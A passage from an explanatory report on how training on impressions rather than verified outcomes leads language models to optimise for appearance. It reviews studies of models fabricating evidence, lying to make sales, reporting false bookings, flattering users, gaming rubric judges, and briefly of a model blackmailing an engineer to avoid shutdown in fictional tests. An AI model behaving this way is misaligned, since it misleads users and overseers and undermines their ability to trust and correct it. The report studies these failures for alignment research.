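To measure R-human, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged outputs for QuALITY, and 10 students with Python experience judged programs for APPS. The QuALITY evaluators had three minutes to read a question, its passage and the model's argument, and decide which answer was right. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether an output came from before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

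Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely improved.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

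These results meet the definition of optimization for appearance given in the first section. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become careless. Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones. They rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two QuALITY set-ups and for 90% in programming, although with only ten programmers the programming result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

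Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the evaluators' explanations to see what had changed. On QuALITY, both the starting and the trained models produced invented evidence. The starting model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence fitted the answer. In one case, made-up economic statistics convinced an evaluator that a wrong answer was right.

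On APPS, wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied instead on their own tests, which were simple, like those in training. These programs are a counterexample to the previous section's suggestion that readers may easily notice errors that exploit a check, because the check in training and the evaluators both relied on simple tests.

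Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. Such a detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but theirs did little better than chance on the models trained in this study.

### Training on true correctness instead

Wen and colleagues come closer to answering this report's central question in an appendix to the paper. They trained models on R* itself, by rewarding correct answers on QuALITY and programs that passed every test on APPS, and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions.

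In this control run, correctness did improve, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under R-train. The control run replaced a judge with a correctness check on QuALITY, but on APPS it replaced two easy tests with the full suite, so the programming result compares a weak check with a stronger one.

On the programming task, programmers became more confident and better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched the programs' correctness more closely. On QuALITY, the reward covered only the choice of answer, so training did nothing to improve the arguments. Evaluators generally found them unconvincing and often reported being unsure. A model trained this way may be right more often, but people may still struggle to learn from it or find good reasons to trust it.

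### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who published their re-examination on the ICLR conference's 2026 blog track, set out to extend the experiment to AI feedback. They ran the published code with the general reward model and reproduced the training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policies each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model supplied with the code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

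They traced this to the code, which cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average story's length, before giving it to the policy. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the shortened and full versions, and estimated that the policy lacked enough information to determine the right answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. The reward models did not receive the story. They scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

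In most cases, the policy couldn't derive the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it. A policy can still raise its reward in that situation by producing more persuasive arguments. Chandna and colleagues think these faults undermine the paper's claim to have studied a standard RLHF pipeline.

They repaired the set-up with the general reward model and trained again. Both the policy and the reward model now received the whole story, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

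Chandna and colleagues also ran an ablation, undoing some of their changes to see which ones mattered. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for much of the improvement. Yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. In their summary, they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, but this run suggests that the choice of model or the prompts also mattered. They did not test those two changes separately.

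Chandna and colleagues' test for reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, which this report's definition of optimization for appearance does not. If the reward in the ablation rose while accuracy stayed near chance, the arguments may still have become more convincing without becoming more correct. Only a new round of human evaluation could settle this, and the team did not run one.

They retrained the policy in only one of the three set-ups. The task-specific reward model never received the story either, but nobody in this exchange tested a repaired version. In the programming set-up, they found that the code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit might have encouraged dense code that is harder to read. They did not retrain on that task, but they would have been somewhat surprised if these limits explained most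 of the effect. The programming result is therefore less doubtful than the QuALITY results, but it is evidence about a weak check.

### The original team's reply

The original team replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to simulate flawed supervision. They said they had neither instructed the models to deceive anyone nor deliberately rewarded deception. They also said that truncation is common in popular training software and that smaller companies may not be able to afford long inputs. They argued that withholding the passage was realistic, because people with little time can't check a long article for every answer. They accepted that where unintended deception begins is debatable, and they thought it worth studying how details such as truncation affect it.

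The point about time has some merit. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes around 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had three. But they could at least look up a quotation or check a claim against the passage, while the reward model had nothing to check against. It simulated a judge with less information than the people whose approval the study was measuring. The reply also describes the work as a "model organism", an artificial case built to study a problem, although the paper had contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with earlier studies that used rewards designed to be hacked.

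The QuALITY experiments show that a policy can learn to persuade people when its reward model lacks the evidence needed to judge the policy's answers. They are much weaker evidence that RLHF has this effect when annotators and reward models are reasonably well informed. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this study shows how often ordinary training on annotators' feedback produces misleading answers.

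### A better-informed judge

The repaired run still trained on impressions rather than verified outcomes. The answer key measured its accuracy but played no part in training. The reward came from a general reward model that read an argument and estimated its quality. The repair gave the reward model the story needed to assess the argument, and gave the policy enough text to find the right answer. Being right then became a practical way to earn a high reward.

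The prompts for the repaired run describe one narrow check, in which a program compares each quotation with the story and marks whether it matches word for word. This would stop a policy from presenting invented quotations as real, the kind of fabrication that misled evaluators in the original study. The check doesn't show whether a genuine quotation supports the answer, so the reward model still has to judge that.

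The control run and the repair therefore suggest different remedies. Wen and colleagues obtained more correct and less misleading answers by taking the reward from an answer key, while Chandna and colleagues obtained more correct answers by giving an impression-based judge better evidence. More than a quarter of the repaired policy's answers were still wrong, and it is unknown whether these mistakes were more convincing than before. A direct comparison would need the same model, the full stories and human evaluators in both cases, with the reward coming from an answer key in one and a reward model in the other.

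*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study from November, calls Wen and colleagues' study the closest earlier result and uses the failure of their detector to decide how to interpret a failure of its own. Invented references are a useful test case because they can make an answer look well sourced to any reader who doesn't check them. The study points out that preference-based training leaves out this time-consuming check. Opening a cited source takes an annotator longer than choosing between two answers, but it can establish whether the source exists and supports the claim.

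## Ratings given at once and ratings given after the consequences

A user who asks a chatbot which television to buy can rate the advice when the chat ends or after the television arrives. A user who rates it when the chat ends has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and bases much of that prediction on what the chatbot said. Training on these early ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for raising false hopes. Lang and colleagues' evaluators could be misled because they saw only part of what an assistant had done, but even a user who has seen everything can be misled about what will happen next.

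### The forecast inside a rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate two ways in which a conversation affects the user's rating. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the chat ends, including whatever the chatbot has led them to believe. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, such as which televisions have which features. $U(s,z)$ is the benefit that the user can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act on $z$. In simplified notation, a user who rates the chat at once reports its *foresight value*:

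$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $b(z)$ is the user's own belief about the world. The *hindsight value* replaces that belief with a separate source, $W$:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

If users wait for real consequences, $W$ is the world itself. In Liang and colleagues' reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), $W$ is a language model, called a *world model*, that predicts what would have happened.

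The user's state of mind affects the foresight value in two ways, because it determines both what they do and how well they expect it to turn out. It affects the hindsight value only through what they do, so a chatbot can raise that value only by leading the user to a decision that scores higher under $W$.

Suppose a user needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of those on sale has it. Buying nothing is worth 0, buying a television without 8K is worth −1, and buying a suitable one at the best price would be worth 1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the user buys nothing and both values are 0. If it falsely claims that option A has 8K, and the user thinks this claim has a probability $p$ of being true, buying option A looks worth

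$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

The user buys if $p$ is above one half, which also makes the foresight value positive. Any lie convincing enough to make the sale therefore earns a better immediate rating than the truth, even though its hindsight value is −1.

This argument doesn't require a perfect world model. If $W$ wrongly gives option A a 20% chance of having 8K, the purchase scores −0.6 instead of −1, so the lie is still penalised. The chatbot can't change that 20% by what it tells the user, provided that developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input. But if $W$ put the chance above 50%, training would favour steering users to option A. Hindsight simulation removes the reward for creating false hopes, but a policy can still exploit mistakes that the world model already makes.

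The length of the wait also matters. Liang and colleagues show that if benefits count for less the later they come, by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, then looking $N$ steps ahead measures the difference between two policies to within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible benefits per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and benefits between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10. The error can be as large as 3.1 after ten steps but only about 0.05 after fifty. A longer wait captures more of the harm, though critics of outcome rewards object that it can also reward hidden plans that take many steps.

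### Training on simulated purchases

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, a simulated user with a firm requirement chose one of three options or none. Each option had a price and eight features, some marked "not specified". The chatbot could see the features, but the user had to ask about them.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user and served as the world model, so both the raters and the outcomes in training were simulated. It compared pairs of conversations and rated which service was more satisfactory, which gave 10,000 training comparisons per task. Under immediate feedback, it gave its rating after the simulated user had made a decision but before it was shown the result. Under *partial hindsight*, it was first shown whether the chosen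 option met the requirement.

Liang and colleagues measured true utility separately:

- 0 if the user chose nothing.
- −1 if the chosen option did not meet the requirement.
- If it did, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price of the chosen one. A user who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when another cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

The table gives average satisfaction and utility for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. One group of models was trained with PPO, the algorithm described in the previous section, and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model.

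| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, and none scores below −1. An average of −0.71 therefore means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement, even though their satisfaction was near the maximum. Utility fell during training while satisfaction rose. This matches the definition of optimization for appearance, except that nobody measured a false positive rate.

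Partial hindsight made utility positive, but 0.18 is modest, since a customer who never bought anything would have scored 0. Liang and colleagues also replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own, much weaker one. With PPO, utility was still 0.12, which supports their claim that an inaccurate world model can help. The pattern was the same in the restaurant and course tasks with Llama-3-8B, where immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility, and partial hindsight raised utility.

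Partial hindsight can leave out facts about the options a customer didn't choose. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended A as the only suitable choice. The customer bought A and would have learned that it had adjustable racks, but not that B was cheaper. Liang and colleagues warn that this kind of feedback might still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices. They also tried *oracle hindsight*, in which the evaluator learns everything about all the options, and found that utility and satisfaction rose together.

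### Transfer to other tasks, and a test with people

Training only on shopping also changed models' accuracy on unrelated tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, immediate feedback lowered accuracy below the original model's and partial hindsight raised it above. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a text contains invented information, immediate feedback lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 57% to 50% on question answering and from 58% to 51% on summaries. Partial hindsight instead raised the original scores to 58% and 60%. These gains were small, and much of the difference between the two trained models came from the accuracy lost with immediate feedback.

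The follow-up paper *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested whether the models trained on immediate feedback were indifferent to truth. It concluded that this indifference emerges systematically when training optimizes too greedily for people's stated preferences.

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online to test whether people would fare better with the hindsight-trained model. Each participant received one of ten shopping scenarios and could ask about a product's price or the feature they needed. Half got answers from a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half from one trained on partial hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

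| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants' first ratings hardly distinguished the two models, although the immediate-feedback model left people much worse off. Those ratings correlated significantly with participants' true utility only for the hindsight-trained model. Liang and colleagues found false claims in 80% of the scenarios for the immediate-feedback model and in none for the hindsight-trained model.

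The differences in utility and regret are too large to be chance variation among participants. But all the participants saw answers written in advance for the same ten scenarios, so the study samples only a small part of each model's behaviour. A separate check of the simulated user also covered only ten scenarios. The simulated user's preferences matched the majority of 30 people in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time.

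Consequences are also easy to simulate in shopping, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. A world model would have far more trouble predicting the consequences of advising someone to leave a job. Even with a good prediction, the evaluator's rating is still an impression, although a better-informed one.

### Training on users' own ratings

Developers can also collect ratings from a chatbot's users, which cost almost nothing and come from people with a stake in the answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study the risks of training on such ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations.

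In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down, so the model learned to report a successful booking. In another task, modelled on therapy, simulated users who wanted encouragement for drug use, violence or theft rewarded replies that gave it, and the model learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

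Most real users would not reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues varied the share who did. When only 2% of users were "gameable", the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest properly. It could identify the gameable users from their background descriptions, which hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Training on paid annotators' ratings carries less of this risk because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator, whereas a user's messages can show what that user will reward.

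The safeguards tested had mixed results. One used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from reporting false bookings, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking at all. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy task, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. But it improved models' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests could have missed the problem.

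Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies, and they call one of their four tasks unrealistic. Their experiments show how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how often real people give it. Some evidence on how often they do has since come from deployed chatbots.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

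OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the developers had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

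Thumbs data were one of several suspected causes. OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, a tendency that annotators share. It gave no figures for how the model would have behaved without the thumbs data.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its other automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it, as measured by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' positive response. The decision therefore relied partly on the same kind of immediate reaction that the new reward signal had trained the model to produce, so a model that had learned to please people quickly could be expected to pass.

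OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which makes feedback depend more on how users judge responses in hindsight. It later promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good, so that slower, more expert judgement can overrule users' ratings.

### What real users' reactions reward

A better-controlled example comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The training reward used the same weights for helpfulness and safety in all three versions, but the weight on predicted Love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

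The version with the highest weight received 28% more Love reactions than the baseline, up from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, but its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. For the middle version, reactions rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons, so the result shows a conflict between two kinds of impression rather than a loss measured against facts.

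The reward model had learned that users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of messages with that word rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who were still talking. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

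The real reactions rose as intended, unlike in the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, where the proxy score rose while the score it was meant to predict fell. The reward model had also predicted the reactions well across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. But users give hearts to warmth and farewells, and a chatbot can produce more of both without being more useful. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

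Han and colleagues also considered slower signals. Users who gave more Love reactions on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. But whether a user comes back depends on much more than any one message, and they caution that such long-term signals are much harder to model. Feedback given after a delay is better informed, but it is harder to trace to a particular output.

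Asking for a rating later helps only if the user has noticed the harm by then. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for interactions that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Each kind had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

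They then looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, such as by sending a message it had drafted, but stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Some of the users with false beliefs had ended relationships or lost money because of them, and most expressed continued belief instead of regret.

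The first result is partly a product of the method, because the classifier often identified such cases by users' expressions of regret. The second is a more serious problem for hindsight feedback. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, evaluators learned the relevant fact before rating, but a person who never learns it may give the same high rating a year later.

Sharma and colleagues also caution that they can't know how users would have rated a different answer in the same conversation. Training may not reproduce the preference that raw ratings show. The researchers took 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such behaviour and used a standard Anthropic preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 responses. The chosen responses were harmful about as often as random picks would have been, so the preference model did little to encourage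 the behaviour and did not prevent it.

### Sales, votes and engagement

A company could count purchases instead of asking for ratings. A purchase is an established fact, but it records a customer's reaction to a sales pitch, usually before they have used the product. It shows that the pitch persuaded them, but not whether the product suited them. Votes are limited in the same way as a measure of a candidate's merit, as is social media engagement as a measure of a post's accuracy.

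In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between two messages at a time.

El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that most of the simulated audience preferred. Text feedback also trains it to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. Another model, GPT-4o, then compared messages with their source material and flagged misleading ones. The table shows how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, and the share of messages flagged before and after training.

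| Task and model | Training | Preferred | Flagged as misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
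| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The paper's abstract pairs some of its best-known figures even though they come from different training runs. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama's rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama's training on text feedback. That 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single run.

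Misleading content rose in most of the runs, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when silicone did not appear in the product description. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The link between deception and success is less clear. Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by more than half, but its sales barely rose, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the pitches had become more persuasive to real readers, but it doesn't show that false claims were the reason.

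The set-up explains why training failed to discourage false claims. The audience saw only the two messages, not the product description, biography or article behind them, so the model was not penalized for appealing inventions. Sales can also be a badly misleading measure. At least 71% of the simulated customers of Liang and colleagues' immediate-feedback chatbot made an unsuitable purchase, and a shop that rewarded the chatbot for each sale would have counted every such purchase as a success. Subtracting returns would give a better measure, but only for products whose faults buyers discover in time to return them.

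## Constitutional methods: a model judges text against written principles

Customers, users and many annotators apply their own standards when they choose between two messages. Constitutional methods replace these raters with a language model that applies written standards, which developers can read and edit. The model's score is still an impression because the model judges only text.

### Constitutional AI step by step

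Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without any human labels marking harmful outputs. They started from a model that RLHF had taught only to be helpful, and which often complied with harmful requests. The method has five steps:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content. It then criticises its answer in the light of a written principle and rewrites it. It does this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
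2. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
3. This new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model reads both, together with a principle, and picks the less harmful one. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label.
4. A preference model, which is another name for a reward model, learns from these labels and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
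5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the preference model's score, as in RLHF.

The first two steps involve no scoring and rely on the assumption that rewriting improves an answer. From the third step on, the score depends on how an answer reads to a model. Under one principle, the model picks the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". None of the steps includes a check of what would happen if a user followed the answer.

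One of the paper's examples shows the difference. A user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends VeryEasyHack, an app it has made up. In its critique, the model objects that hacking invades privacy and may be illegal, and it then revises the answer to advise against it. The revision is better, but the critique addresses what the text seems to offer and never mentions that the app is invented. A user who followed the original advice would have found nothing to install.

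Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revised answers were better. For large models, asking for a revision directly worked almost as well as asking for a critique first. Using more principles did not raise harmlessness scores, though the researchers expected it to make the answers more varied.

In tests with crowdworkers, the resulting models were less harmful than RLHF models at the same level of helpfulness. But Bai and colleagues had told the workers to prefer answers that explained the model's objections over equally harmless answers that dodged the question. The RLHF model trained for harmlessness had learned from older comparisons, which were made without that instruction and probably rewarded evasion, so the test favoured the new method.

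Too much training made the models harsh or formulaic. They began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help, but they judged it only by reading samples.

They also got better results by limiting the label probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, when the judging model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned more extreme responses. The log-odds rule from the section on RLHF may explain why. A 99% label trains the preference model toward a reward gap of about 4.6 between two answers, compared with 0.41 for a 60% label.

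### Teaching the policy the principles

The 2022 method trains the final model on revisions and labels, but not on the principles used to produce them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of its safety policy. A reasoning model first answers prompts with the relevant policy in its instructions, and a reward model that is also given the policy filters the answers. Developers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the prompts and filtered answers, so that it learns to recall the policy while reasoning. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score its answers.

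OpenAI calls this a mix of process- and outcome-based supervision, although the "outcome" is a model's impression of the answer. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted more attempts to bypass its safety rules than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI later used the method to teach o3 a specification against scheming. Covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, though the model may have behaved better partly because it recognised it was being tested.

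In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles for Claude with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic now prefers explanation and judgement to fixed rules, which can work badly in unforeseen situations, but it keeps some absolute prohibitions. Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and model answers and to rank possible responses. The rankings continue the AI comparisons of 2022, but Anthropic did not say in its announcement how much of the training reward comes from them.

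*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a part of this training meant to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI judge had confirmed that the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by the score of the preference model used in RLHF did even worse, probably because that model was a poor guide to proper behaviour in such situations.

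A different kind of data worked far better. Claude wrote advice for users facing ethical dilemmas, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Training on the rewritten answers cut misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting step. This method closely resembles the 2022 revision stage. The policy imitates examples, so it has no score to exploit, but nothing checks whether the advice would have turned out well. Kutasov and colleagues still rely on reinforcement learning, and they say fully aligning a model would also require a way to keep its rewards consistent with the constitution.

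Principles can also change what a model learns from other training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first trained on documents about different specifications.

### Rubrics as rewards

A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt, while rubrics usually give each prompt its own criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubric scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, to extend the method to tasks without an answer key.

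*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sets out the usual calculation. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes something undesirable. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion holds and to 0 if it does not. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming a warning sign, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor and −2 for suggesting an unsafe dose. Totals can range from −2 to 8, so 2 is added to give a score out of 10. An answer that names the sign and suggests the unsafe dose, but doesn't mention a doctor, scores 5/10. Removing the dose would raise the score to 7/10, but adding a line about seeing a doctor would raise it to 8/10, so the policy gains more from adding the line than from removing the dangerous advice.

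Real rubrics have a similar imbalance. In the same paper's training rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or confirm that something was absent.

The paper trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, it measured how often a panel of three stronger models unanimously disagreed with the judge on criteria the judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the rate of unanimous disagreement rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

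The undeserved credit fell into three groups of similar size. The judges accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited a point the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of a specific claim. Both judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

Using a stronger judge did not fix the rubrics' flaws. The same panel of models compared answers to medical questions from before and after training with that judge. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers after training were longer and contained more false claims. These ratings also come from models,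 and the study trained each version only once.

Yang, Guo and colleagues found a similar divergence in a newer model from the same family in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers on separate benchmarks. On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

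Yang and colleagues blame generic criteria such as "well-organized", which appear in many rubrics. A policy that learns to open with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy that criterion wherever it appears, whatever the summary contains. They therefore ignore a random selection of criteria at each step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. With about half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science. Scores still fell after their peak, by 16.4 points in science. Dropping criteria at random does not change which answers the rubric favours on average, so it can't add a missing penalty for false claims. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in rubrics before training begins.

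### Weaknesses in the judge

A model judge may also reward features that no criterion mentions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect by planting such preferences. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They tested each bonus on instruction following and medical advice with a 4-billion-parameter policy.

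The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. It tended to find a feature sooner when it already appeared more often in good answers. In instruction following, the policy began exploiting the favoured words after about 116 steps and self-praise after about 478. In the two runs without exploitation, the rewarded feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover.

The table gives scores on a benchmark for each task. Higher is better.

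| Reward used in training | Instruction following | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric score alone | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Rubric score and bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
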